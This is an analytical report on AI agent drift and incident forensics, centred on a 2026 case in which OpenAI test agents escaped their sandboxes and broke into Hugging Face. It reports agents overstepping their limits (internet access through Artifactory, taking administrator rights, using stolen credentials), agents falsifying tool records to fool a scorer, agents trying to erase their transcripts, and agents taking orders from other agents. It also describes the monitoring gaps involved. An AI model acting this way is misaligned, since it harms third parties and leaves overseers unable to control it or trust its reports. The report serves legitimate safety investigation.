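Permissions tend to widen because a missing permission interrupts someone's work, while an unnecessary one usually causes no trouble until something goes wrong. Direct evidence is limited. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions that, for convenience, many users set blanket rules that allow any command of a certain kind, but it gives no figures on how such rules accumulate.

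Supervision is better documented. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company analysed how people use Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is everything the agent does before it stops or the user steps in.)

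Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, since a user who approves every action has less need to interrupt. But the figures don't show how many mistakes either group catches. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start, and part of the increase may come from users changing a default they disliked.

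Interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Relaxing supervision on that evidence looks more like learning than drift, but a supervisor who correctly believes that an agent usually succeeds can still miss a rare, serious failure. Passi and Singh argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee because people grow complacent. The fall in rejections during Anthropic's earlier experiment with dangerous commands is consistent with this.

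### Surrounding systems

The best field evidence comes from an agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) analysed 2,611 interviews that human reviewers had scored between March and August 2026. The firm's change log listed three releases in that period that affected the agent's behaviour. After correction for differences between reviewers, the agent's score improved by 0.53 standard deviations.

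The largest step, of 0.34, came in late May, seven weeks after the latest release, and no logged change explains it. Someone may have changed a setting that the log did not cover, the supplier may have updated the model under the same name, or the interviews may have changed. Software jobs, for instance, grew from 17% to 27% of interviews between March and May. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without a new evaluation, the firm could no longer have told whether a change as large as its biggest release had happened. The estimate is rough, with a range of one to 21 weeks.

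A reviewer who joined in May scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than a colleague, which made the raw average look flat while the agent was improving. The improvement appeared only after correcting for differences between reviewers. An investigator who relies on ratings should check who gave them and whether at least one person rated throughout.

Changes to the scaffold can look harmless too. Shao and colleagues used software to optimise a model's workflow for coding tasks. The new workflow had the model make three attempts, then combined them into one answer. The refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the final step favoured more detailed answers, including dangerous ones.

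### Telling drift from its lookalikes

A single violation, such as one split refund, may be a chance result of how the model samples its output. To call it drift, an investigator has to show that the rate of such violations rose across many comparable runs. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends measuring normal variation by repeating a task with the model version, settings, tools and starting memory fixed. Kaplan does something similar with a "null test", which compares two samples from one unchanged model. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) calls normal variation "baseline behavioural drift", although it involves no change over time.

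**A rule may have been wrong from the start.** Investigators can tell from the earliest runs under it. If the agent already split 44 claims in the first month, its practice did not drift, and the more likely fault is a policy that left unclear whether the limit applied to payments or claims. Menon and colleagues found that part of the apparent drift in their experiment came from an ambiguous prompt, which omitted that the agent's budget included shares it already held. GPT-5-mini struggled to follow its goal fully under that prompt but followed it consistently once the wording was explicit.

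An **outside attack** depends on material that someone without authority supplied to change the agent's behaviour. If an attack caused the splits, they would be concentrated in claims that contain this material or that came after the agent stored it in memory, and they would stop when investigators reran the claims without it. Drift would instead show up in ordinary claims from unconnected customers. The source of the material matters as well as its effect, because a colleague's sincere code comment and an intruder's fake one could influence a coding agent in the same way.

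**An agent's behavior can change suddenly after an update.** Daily counts of the behavior around the update date show whether the change was sudden or gradual. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that an effect averaging 1.176 in eight runs of GPT-4o in May 2026 was exactly zero in all eight runs in June, with the same procedure and the same dated model name. The paper attributes this to a silent update. In the refund case, the largest monthly increase was 12 splits out of a total rise of 40, so no single jump accounts for most of the rise.

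But an abrupt change can happen without an update. The simulated customer-service agent collapsed after one well-rated refund. The collapse was too abrupt to count as drift, although the agent's memory had been building up for 60 rounds. Much of the change in the micro1 agent's score also came in steps.

### Can an agent drift if its weights never change?

Drift is a gap between approved and actual practice. An agent's practice can change even when its model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds to an input, stay the same.

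Let $c$ stand for everything the model receives before it acts: the prompt, the claim, its notes and the results from its tools. The chance that the agent splits a claim in month $t$ is

$$P_t(\text{split}) = \sum_c P_t(c)\,P(\text{split} \mid c).$$

With fixed weights and settings, $P(\text{split} \mid c)$ stays the same, but $P_t(c)$ can still change as notes accumulate, tools slow down or different claims arrive. In the portfolio and coding experiments, drift occurred within single runs, without any change to a model's weights.

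If the mix of inputs stays the same from month to month, the agent's behaviour can vary but cannot drift. The deployment can still drift, because people may reject fewer of the splits the agent proposes. An operator who uses a hosted model also can't be sure that $P(\text{split} \mid c)$ has stayed the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested the same fixed version of a model in June and August and found that in August it refused two questions it had answered in June. The paper concludes that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior", because the provider controls how the model runs.

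The definition also requires each step to seem acceptable when taken. The people and automatic checks around the model accept the steps. The model itself does not compare this month's splits with last month's and get used to them, as NASA's engineers did with O-ring erosion. In the refund case, the payment system allowed every payment, and each monthly total looked much like the previous one. If a manager had objected in the third month and the splits had continued, the later ones would be violations that someone failed to stop rather than drift.

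"Drift" can therefore describe an agent whose weights never change, as long as the investigator specifies what did change. If the investigator writes only that "the agent drifted", engineers could replace the model but leave the note recommending split refunds in the agent's memory.

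## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, traced from May to July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, since May agents had been leaving each other messages and reaching the internet against the rules, and staff had noticed signs of trouble three times before the break-in.

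### Approved limits and actual behaviour

Most of these agents worked in sandboxes without open internet access. Many could install software packages through Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own network, and some could also read web pages through a controlled cache. Agents on separate tasks were supposed to work alone.

In June and July, many of the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure its models' full capabilities. Of the two models involved in the break-in, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of it, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a small part.

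| Date (2026) | Approved | Happening |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Training tasks in sandboxes, with packages from Artifactory | An agent that cannot reach the files its task needs tries to get online through Artifactory and fails. Four days later, another leaves a note there asking for a missing file. Others do the same, and the notes become a message board. |
| 26 May | The same limits, with the web cache for some runs | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory. In an unrelated run, agents go online through the cache and use other people's exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face. At about this time an internal team sees message-board activity and disallowed internet access. |
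| 26–27 June | ExploitGym attacks on assigned targets | Agents make themselves administrators of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raises an alert the next day. On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop. |
| 4–6 July | A rebuilt Artifactory with tighter limits | Agent traffic crashes the old Artifactory late on 4 July. Responders find an unauthorized administrator account, and OpenAI closes the flaw behind it. |
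| 7–10 July | Cyber evaluations restart on 7 July | On 8 July agents are online again and have a new message board. On 10 July an agent finds 14 working credentials for Hugging Face accounts and shares them. |
| 11–13 July | The same evaluations | Agents run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copy some private data and four private code repositories. |
| 19 July | The same evaluations | Agents gain administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. An alert comes at 12:03 UTC, and staff start stopping the runs at 17:37. |
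| 20–21 July | OpenAI blocks ExploitGym altogether | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in at Hugging Face and discloses this the next day. |

Agents in ExploitGym were asked to attack software, so whether an attack was authorized depended on its target. Hugging Face's servers were not an approved target. On 13 May, an agent with approved web access used a stranger's exposed credential to search Hugging Face for a file. Nobody had authorized it to use someone else's account.

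The on-call staff's advice of 27 June is harder to classify. They tolerated agents' use of Artifactory as a message board but did not authorize it. They knew about the practice and let the run continue, which could be read as OpenAI accepting it, but they were deciding whether the run had to stop. Nothing published suggests that they could change the rules on contact between agents, or that they meant to. Likewise, the restart on 7 July approved only evaluations within the repaired limits.

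Some agents recognized these limits. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published with the technical report, one agent held back from running code on Hugging Face's systems because its task covered only the assigned target. A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorization, although the second had no authority to pass on. Other agents read the board and refused to join in.

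### Hugging Face's timeline

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by an "autonomous agent framework" and said the company did not know which model was behind it. The company's fuller account of 27 July, *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, dates the intrusion's roughly 17,600 actions to between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. Fortune (2026) reports that most of them failed.

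The two companies' accounts are consistent. OpenAI dates the first leak from Hugging Face's production servers to 04:38 UTC on 11 July. The last action on Hugging Face's list came 2.4 days later, close to the roughly two and a half days that Hugging Face says the agents spent inside its systems. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* peak at 7,677 actions on 11 July, but they also include 4,914 actions on 9 and 10 July, so more than a quarter of the total came before the first leak.

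Hugging Face's timeline starts after the notes in May, the alert in June and the restart. Without OpenAI's account, the incident would look like a sudden attack lasting less than five days.

Neither company could identify the attackers on its own. On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. (Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* lists this contact under 16 July.) On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's own agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its breach, and had seen the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

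The first public accounts of the incident contained mistakes. In its disclosure of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the second model "pre-release", and a week later added that it had never intended to release the model. OpenAI also wrote that its security team had discovered "this anomalous activity internally". The August report shows that the alert came on 19 July, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended, and concerned separate activity on OpenAI's own network. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that Hugging Face also corrected its account, including the length of the campaign and the role of third parties.

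### Leveson's accident analysis method

The dates do not explain why OpenAI's staff let the evaluations continue. Leveson developed a method for such questions called CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on System Theory. It treats an accident as a loss of control over a system, to which people may contribute even if every part works as designed. The method has five steps:

1. Collect the basic facts, including the hazard, the limits that were meant to contain it, and the events. Turn the events into questions without assigning blame.
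2. Draw the control structure: who or what was supposed to control what, which instructions went down, and which reports came back up.
3. For each person, group or device in that structure, find out what it was responsible for, what it did, and why.
4. Look for weaknesses that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication, conflicting goals or changes over time.
5. Recommend changes to the structure.

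The third step relies on what Leveson calls a process model, a controller's beliefs about the thing it controls. A pilot who believes the landing gear is down will land, and if the belief is wrong, telling pilots to be more careful won't help much. An investigator should ask where the belief came from and what information would have corrected it. CAST therefore discourages statements such as "the operator failed to stop the run", which judge the operator with knowledge the operator may not have had.

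At OpenAI, the hazard was that agents would act on systems outside their tasks. Executives set the timetable and provided the resources. Research and infrastructure staff built the tasks and sandboxes, while monitoring tools and responders tracked the resulting activity. The table shows what each group appears to have known. Some entries in the last column are inferences, because OpenAI has published little about who told whom.

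| Group | Responsible for | What it knew or could see | What apparently did not reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers of tasks and tests | Tasks that agents could solve as intended | None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks | Agents stuck on a task were probing the systems around them |
| Builders of the sandboxes | Letting agents install packages while keeping them off the internet | The sandbox had passed OpenAI's tests | Agents had got online through Artifactory in May |
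| Internal team, late May | Undisclosed | Message-board activity and disallowed internet access | Unknown |
| On-call staff, 27 June | Advising whether an alert required stopping a run | The suspicious activity came from ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board | Agents had been online in May, and had taken control of Artifactory the day before |
| Leaders of the response, 5 July | Containing the compromise of Artifactory | Agents had gained administrator access through a flaw | The message board existed, and other staff had seen it twice |
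| Executives | Timetable, staff and resources | Two employees had warned that testing lacked proper monitoring | Unknown |

### Why the decisions made sense at the time

The designers had reason to include very hard tasks, because a test that every model passes cannot show how capable the best one is. The impossible tasks in training, however, were accidents. The 8 May task referred to online documents, but the agent had no internet access. OpenAI says it tries to repair such tasks but cannot catch every one in training runs of that size. A designer who looks only at scores cannot distinguish an agent that gives up from one that spends hours searching for a way out of the sandbox, because both fail the task.

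The sandbox builders had to let agents install software without giving them access to the open internet. An internal package service was a sensible compromise, as long as it was secure. But it also gave agents on unrelated tasks a shared place to write, which did not matter until some of them began looking for each other.

OpenAI gives no reason for the advice of 27 June. A likely reason is that ExploitGym was a hacking test with some safeguards off, so suspicious network activity looked like part of the test. The on-call staff had also traced the alert to a known source inside the company, which would often be enough to close a case. If they believed the sandbox was secure, letting the run finish was reasonable. The sighting in May could have corrected that belief if they had known about it.

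Another possible factor is that 27 June was a Saturday. The alerts of 5 and 19 July came on Sundays. OpenAI has not said how many people were on duty on those days or whether they had the authority to stop a run themselves.

On 5 July the leaders of the response dealt quickly with a familiar kind of problem, a compromised service. OpenAI took Artifactory offline, revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and told JFrog about the flaw. These steps would make it safe to restart evaluations if the flaw was the cause of the incident. But if agents looked for a way out whenever a task blocked them, they would look for another route once this one was closed. On 6 July, a day before the cyber evaluations resumed, OpenAI's logs recorded three failed attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service.

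The message board would have suggested this second explanation, but OpenAI says its existence and significance "were not apparent" to these leaders. Yet the staff who handled the 27 June alert had identified the board only eight days earlier. The blog post leaves out the June alert and mentions only the team that saw the board in late May, so its readers could conclude that a research team had not told the security staff. The technical report points to a gap within incident response, between the people who handled the June alert and those who led the response to the next one. OpenAI had also preserved the old Artifactory's storage, so someone could probably have read the messages before the restart, but it is not public whether anyone did.

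The evidence about executives comes from a New York Times article, which The Straits Times reprinted as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). It describes emails in which two employees told top executives, months before the break-in, that the company was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces another passage, in which the employees say that no additional security protocols followed.

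The time saved was easier to see than the safety lost, as with Alaska Airlines' maintenance intervals. This helps explain the executives' answer but does not justify it. The newspaper has not shown that the emails mentioned the message board. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the same report, relays employees' statements that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most everyday security decisions, but it does not identify the executives who answered the emails. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company takes every security report seriously.

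The employees were right about the gap, because OpenAI's existing monitors, which read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI calculates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had already used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

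### Was it drift?

Both the agents' behaviour and the staff's tolerance could have drifted, and the evidence differs.

The best evidence of drift in the agents' behaviour comes from training. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as passing data to another agent, rose sharply. Automatic graders had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit. This process fits the definition of drift because the grader accepted each step and the next round of training built on it.

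The research model had also trained during the weeks when the first message board existed. When evaluations resumed after the repairs, its agents created a new board within two days. OpenAI thinks earlier practice with improvised channels made them more likely to do so.

Three other explanations need no drift. One is capability. A weaker model with the same habits could not have broken into Hugging Face, and OpenAI had only recently begun training this one. Another is that many tasks were impossible, or nearly so. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved make up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

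$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47.$$

Agents presumably worked longer on harder tasks and so had more opportunity to find the board, which may explain some of this. But the pattern means that agents looked for another way because of the tasks themselves.

The remaining explanation is that Artifactory had security flaws that its maker did not know about. When an agent found one, it could get past a restriction that had worked the day before, so the agents' access grew in jumps, on 26 May, 26 June and 8 July. An unusually capable model with an impossible task and a flawed sandbox might have got out on its first day. An agent was already trying to get online on 8 May, before the first note on the message board, so part of the gap between authorized and actual behavior was there at the start.

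The case for drift among the staff is weaker. Over six weeks, different groups saw different small signals and each dealt with its own, as happens before many accidents. In Vaughan's account of NASA, engineers knowingly accepted a little more damage each time. There is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI accepted the June message board because the one in May had done no harm, and at least two employees said the monitoring was unacceptable. This is closer to Rasmussen's ferry company, where no department saw the whole picture.

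On the published evidence, the research model probably drifted during training, which made the break-in more likely. The staff's inaction was mainly a failure to pass on information. Notes from 27 June could change the judgement about the staff. If those on call wrote that agents always did this and it had never mattered, their standard had drifted too. To test the judgement about the model, OpenAI could run ExploitGym on a version saved before the message board appeared. If that version tried to contact other agents just as often, training alongside the board would explain little of the drift.

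### OpenAI's conclusions and its critics

OpenAI identifies four patterns in the agents' behaviour: cheating to earn higher scores, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without approval and adopting goals from each other. It also says it had not applied its commercial products' safeguards to these evaluations. In a later experiment, running the models with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions reduced their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100.

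The technical report calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required a rare combination of events, but its own chronology makes it look less rare. Agents built a message board in May, exchanged messages on a second copy of Artifactory in June and built another board in July. Very hard tasks and long runs were also normal in the evaluation.

OpenAI is less definite about whether its staff should have responded earlier. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the blog post published the same day says "should have", both with the caveat of hindsight. Both wordings imply that someone had the information, but only "should" implies that they ought to have acted on it. Neither document quotes the on-call staff or explains their advice. The technical report's closing list of key events includes the 19 July alert but omits the late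 May sighting and the 27 June alert.

OpenAI's remedies give a clearer picture of what it thinks went wrong. The company is writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts from its reasoning monitors, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June alert was genuine, so if OpenAI had rated it that severe, this rule would have required the on-call staff to pause the run, however important they thought the alert was. But staff did not consider it that severe at the time.

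Critics objected mainly to what OpenAI had left out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the technical report contains almost no reasoning in the models' own words and none from employees. The blog post includes some excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but neither document includes any from employees. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published a separate investigation of the models' behaviour. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, cite its finding that around 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. They found the investigation's limits even more alarming than its findings.

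Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that calling the agents "rogue" draws attention away from management's decisions and could help the company build its defence. The word does hide people's choices to switch off safeguards, leave the monitors off these evaluations and keep to a release schedule. But an inquiry that looked only at managers would miss what training had rewarded. Leveson's method covers both, because it treats the model as one part of a structure that people built and run.

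The records that could explain the decisions of 27 June and 7 July are still inside OpenAI, which says it is separately reviewing how it responds to such incidents. Outsiders may still get to see the records through government investigations. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena in August and that attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve internal documents. By November, a US Senate subcommittee and the Federal Trade Commission had also opened inquiries.

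## What a log proves and how far it can be trusted

A log entry proves that something wrote it. Depending on how the record was made, it may also prove that a particular agent acted at a particular time with someone's approval. Investigators faced this problem on a large scale after the Hugging Face break-in. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices with more than a million message-board entries and over a thousand transcripts. They had to work out how much was missing from these records, and some of what they had was false.

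### Six qualities of a record

A record can be good evidence in one respect and poor evidence in another. The table shows this using the log of the online shop's refund agent.

| Quality | What it requires | Without it, the log can still show | But not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The log contains every event of its kind | That the listed refunds took place | That there were no others |
| Integrity | Nobody has changed the entries since the system stored them | What the log contains now | What it contained at the time |
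| Independence | The agent cannot influence what goes into it | What the agent reported | That the report is true |
| Attribution | Each entry leads to one agent | That someone used the refund account | Which agent did, or whether it was an agent at all |
| Timing | Each entry has a reliable time | That both $150 payments left the account | Whether the customer had already withdrawn the claim |
| Meaning | The log contains what is needed to judge what an act amounted to | That the agent paid $150 twice | That both payments settled one claim, which needed approval |

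A tamper-evident log may not be a full account of what an agent did, though companies often present it as one. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates this with an invented case. A firm claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log is signed, and each entry includes a code computed from the previous entry, so changing an entry later would break the chain. The log passes this check and lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail server delivered four from the agent's account.

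The check is evidence that the three entries weren't altered, but it can't reveal an email the agent never logged. The mail server's record, which is independent of the agent, shows that the log is incomplete. It doesn't show who sent the fourth email, because a person may have used the same account. Zhao also cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues, who planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's scaffold kept about itself. A chain of codes over that log detected none, while a log kept outside the scaffold revealed all 28.

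### The records from OpenAI

OpenAI copied the contents of the agents' main message board on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. About 1.2 million entries began with "zz", the prefix that agents gave their messages. Most were fragments of larger files, because an entry could hold only a short text. The investigators identified 5,855 files, spread over about 1.05 million entries, and decoded 4,489 of them. They also found about 63,000 single messages. Including some items they could not classify, the 1.2 million entries came to a little over 70,000 messages and files. Counting each entry as a message would have overestimated the traffic about 17-fold.

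The other main source was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' full reasoning. For the investigators' first two visits, OpenAI gave them only about 285 of these, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how complete this smaller set was, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators identified the agents behind only three of those. A more thorough search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

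The 285 transcripts were long and detailed, but nothing in them showed how much was missing. The investigators could find out only because they had a separate record, the message board, to compare them with. For the third visit, OpenAI searched the ExploitGym runs of 7 to 13 July for any that mentioned the board's location and supplied 1,196 transcripts, which overlapped with the earlier set.

### How much was still missing

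The investigators repeated the test on the larger collection with a new sample of 100 messages. An AI agent traced 93 to the exact tool calls that wrote them. For six more it found the likely author but not the action, and one message remained untraced. In several of the six cases, the transcript stopped too early or a reset of the agent's sandbox had erased part of it. The more detailed breakdown in METR's appendix adds up to 101, so at least one of its counts is wrong.

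METR concludes that the agents in its collection wrote well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts contain "a bit over 90%" of agent activity on the board. A separate estimate that resets erased 3 to 4% of the agents' activity is consistent with this. But 100 messages is a small sample. For transcript coverage, 93 successes are compatible with a true share of 86% to 97% (the 95% Wilson interval). For authorship, 99 messages led to an agent, which gives a range of about 95% to almost 100%.

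The sample also came from one message board. Agents communicated in other parts of Artifactory and through outside services too, though METR thinks these channels carried only a small minority of the relevant messages. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without ever using the main board could be missing from both the sample and the later set of transcripts. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for recording the actions of AI agents, uses the term "channel-relative completeness" because a complete record of one channel does not show that nothing happened on another.

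The missing tenth may also differ from the rest. Some agents tried to trigger resets to erase parts of their transcripts. METR found no evidence that they succeeded, but a successful reset would have removed some of that evidence. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on reporting security incidents with agents, describes how text that an attacker used to manipulate an agent may likewise exist only briefly and be gone by the time anyone investigates. An investigator can use a 90% complete record to describe what usually happened, but not to rule out a rare event.

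### Falsified tool records

At least 96 of the transcripts, roughly 7%, contained falsified records of tool calls. In one, an agent appears to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". The agents believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts to check whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way, but OpenAI had not set up such a check. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated reason was always to deceive the scorer, not people.

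These entries were already false when the system stored them, so a check for later changes would have passed them. The record had failed because it was not independent of the agent. Zhao's proofs also assume that an agent and the team running it may omit actions from their log but never record one that didn't happen. These falsifications break that assumption, and without it an investigator needs outside evidence for the actions in the log as well as for those missing from it.

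The investigators looked for large or subtle falsifications but found only small, obvious tests. METR argues that if agents had progressed from crude tests to falsifications that left no trace, the investigators should have found some cases in between. This is plausible, but it depends on how well the search worked, and the search missed several of the crude cases. The agents' methods also improved considerably within two days.

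A transcript with a falsified entry can still be useful evidence. The agents' preparations for falsifying entries were visible in their transcripts, so an investigator can place more trust in the tool records from before those preparations began. The reasoning traces also helped, because agents showed little interest in falsifying them and often remarked there that a test had worked.

A log kept by another party is a better check. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes comparing the tool calls an agent reports with the calls that a separate program intercepts, and sorting the mismatches into invented calls, hidden calls, wrong tool names and wrong inputs. Hugging Face's log could serve this purpose for actions that reached its servers, but not for commands that ran only inside OpenAI's sandboxes.

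### Which agent acted

Agents posted under names they chose, and any agent could use any name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another and triggered an action. Some agents then started adding cryptographic signatures. By the end of that day, 19 of them had published keys and sent 429 signed messages, less than 1% of the total. A valid signature showed that the key's holder had sent the message, but it didn't identify that agent's transcript.

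The investigators settled most of this by tracing messages back to transcripts, and concluded that a name usually referred to one agent. Until their third visit, they misunderstood one of the most important names, thinking "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects when it was part of the name of an agent that coordinated many of the others.

Investigators may know which agent took each step and still be unable to identify a single agent that caused the harm. *HANSARD* warns of "attribution laundering", in which several agents divide up a harmful act so that it would have happened even without any one of them. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face and shared their methods, so many steps would probably have happened without any one agent, even if nobody planned it that way. An investigator can report what each agent contributed, but should be careful about saying that one of them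 caused the break-in.

Investigators may also be unable to tell where an action originated. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent OpenClaw, distinguishes actions that a user directly instructed, actions that the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, and actions that the agent started by itself. It classifies an action as "indeterminate" when the evidence cannot settle its origin. Tracing the origin was even harder at OpenAI, because many agents acted on assignments from other agents.

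### When it acted

OpenAI's transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for single actions. OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct these with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example in a reply from a website, and estimated the times in between. If an agent saw the time $t_1$ and later $t_2$, with $n$ steps from one to the other, the estimate for step $k$ is

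$$\hat t = t_1 + \frac{k}{n}\,(t_2 - t_1).$$

Suppose the agent saw the time at 10:00 and, 120 steps later, at 10:40. The formula puts the 30th step at 10:10. But if the first step was a command that ran for 35 minutes, the 30th happened at about 10:36.

To measure such errors, the investigators hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. These figures overstate the method's accuracy because known times tend to occur close together, so the test favoured stretches where times were easy to estimate. The worst estimate was about nine hours off. OpenAI also supplied the true times of 20 actions. The investigators had estimated half of these with the formula, and those estimates were within a few minutes of the true times.

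The estimated times are accurate enough to show that the attack grew rapidly on 11 July, but not always to show which of two agents acted first. One tool record, thought to be falsified, appeared to date from before the message board existed. METR now thinks that the transcript was out of order, that the estimated time was far off, or that the record wasn't falsified.

### When AI agents read the evidence

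Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read all 1,300, so the investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. OpenAI provided the computing, worth about $400,000, for free. The agents searched the full collection 12 times, each time for a different kind of behaviour, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators also read many messages and selected transcript passages themselves.

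The agents doing the analysis made several kinds of error:

- One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time.
- Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
- An early search for deception failed to pick up the falsified tool records.
- A search for agents that had considered alerting a human produced ten results, of which only three to six were real.

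METR was also concerned that the summaries were too charitable. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the seriousness of the behaviour, since other agents on the message board had approved the change. The second agent had in effect accepted the attackers' view that other agents could authorize them.

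The analysis agents may also have been deceptive, which would be more serious. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that analyzed the evidence. METR could not rule out that the model had lied or deliberately misled the investigators, and thought it might have been more likely to do so after reading so many examples of agents colluding. The investigators noticed no specific lie, but were not confident that they would have caught one.

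METR replies that a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time available, though it accepts that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. This is a convincing reason for not having people read everything. But people could still have read a random sample of the passages the agents had judged irrelevant, to estimate how much each search missed. METR checked many individual results but gives no overall error rate for the searches. If the search for falsified records found 80% of the affected transcripts, the true number would be $96/0.8 = 120$, or about 9% of the collection.

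Such errors matter most when the finding is that something did not happen. If a report says an agent falsified something, anyone with access can open the transcript and check, but the finding that no agent tried to alert a human depends almost entirely on the search having missed nothing.

### Questions an action log cannot settle

Suppose a log is complete, accurate and correctly dated. According to Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, it may still be unable to answer the question an investigator has to settle. Janssen considers a plain action log, which shows what an agent did, when, and whether the system permitted it, and four questions:

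- **Did protected data leave the organization?** The log shows that an agent sent a file, but not whether the file contained protected data or whether the recipient was an outsider.
- **Could a person have intervened?** The log shows that the action went ahead, but not whether anyone had the authority and the time to stop it.
- **Did an information barrier hold?** One agent may read confidential files about a deal, and another may write to the trading desk. The log shows two permitted actions, but not whether the message drew on the files.
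- **Was the agent's authority valid when it acted?** The log shows that the agent acted, but not whether someone had withdrawn its authority beforehand.

The argument has a simple general form. Let $L(h)$ be the log that a course of events $h$ leaves behind, and $D(h)$ the true answer to a yes-or-no question about those events. The log can settle the question only if the answer follows from its contents. If there are two possible courses of events with

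$$L(h_1) = L(h_2) \quad \text{but} \quad D(h_1) \neq D(h_2),$$

then nobody can work out the answer from the log alone. In the refund case, a manager's approval may still have been in force when the agent paid at 14:00, or the manager may have withdrawn it by email at 13:50. The payment log would be the same.

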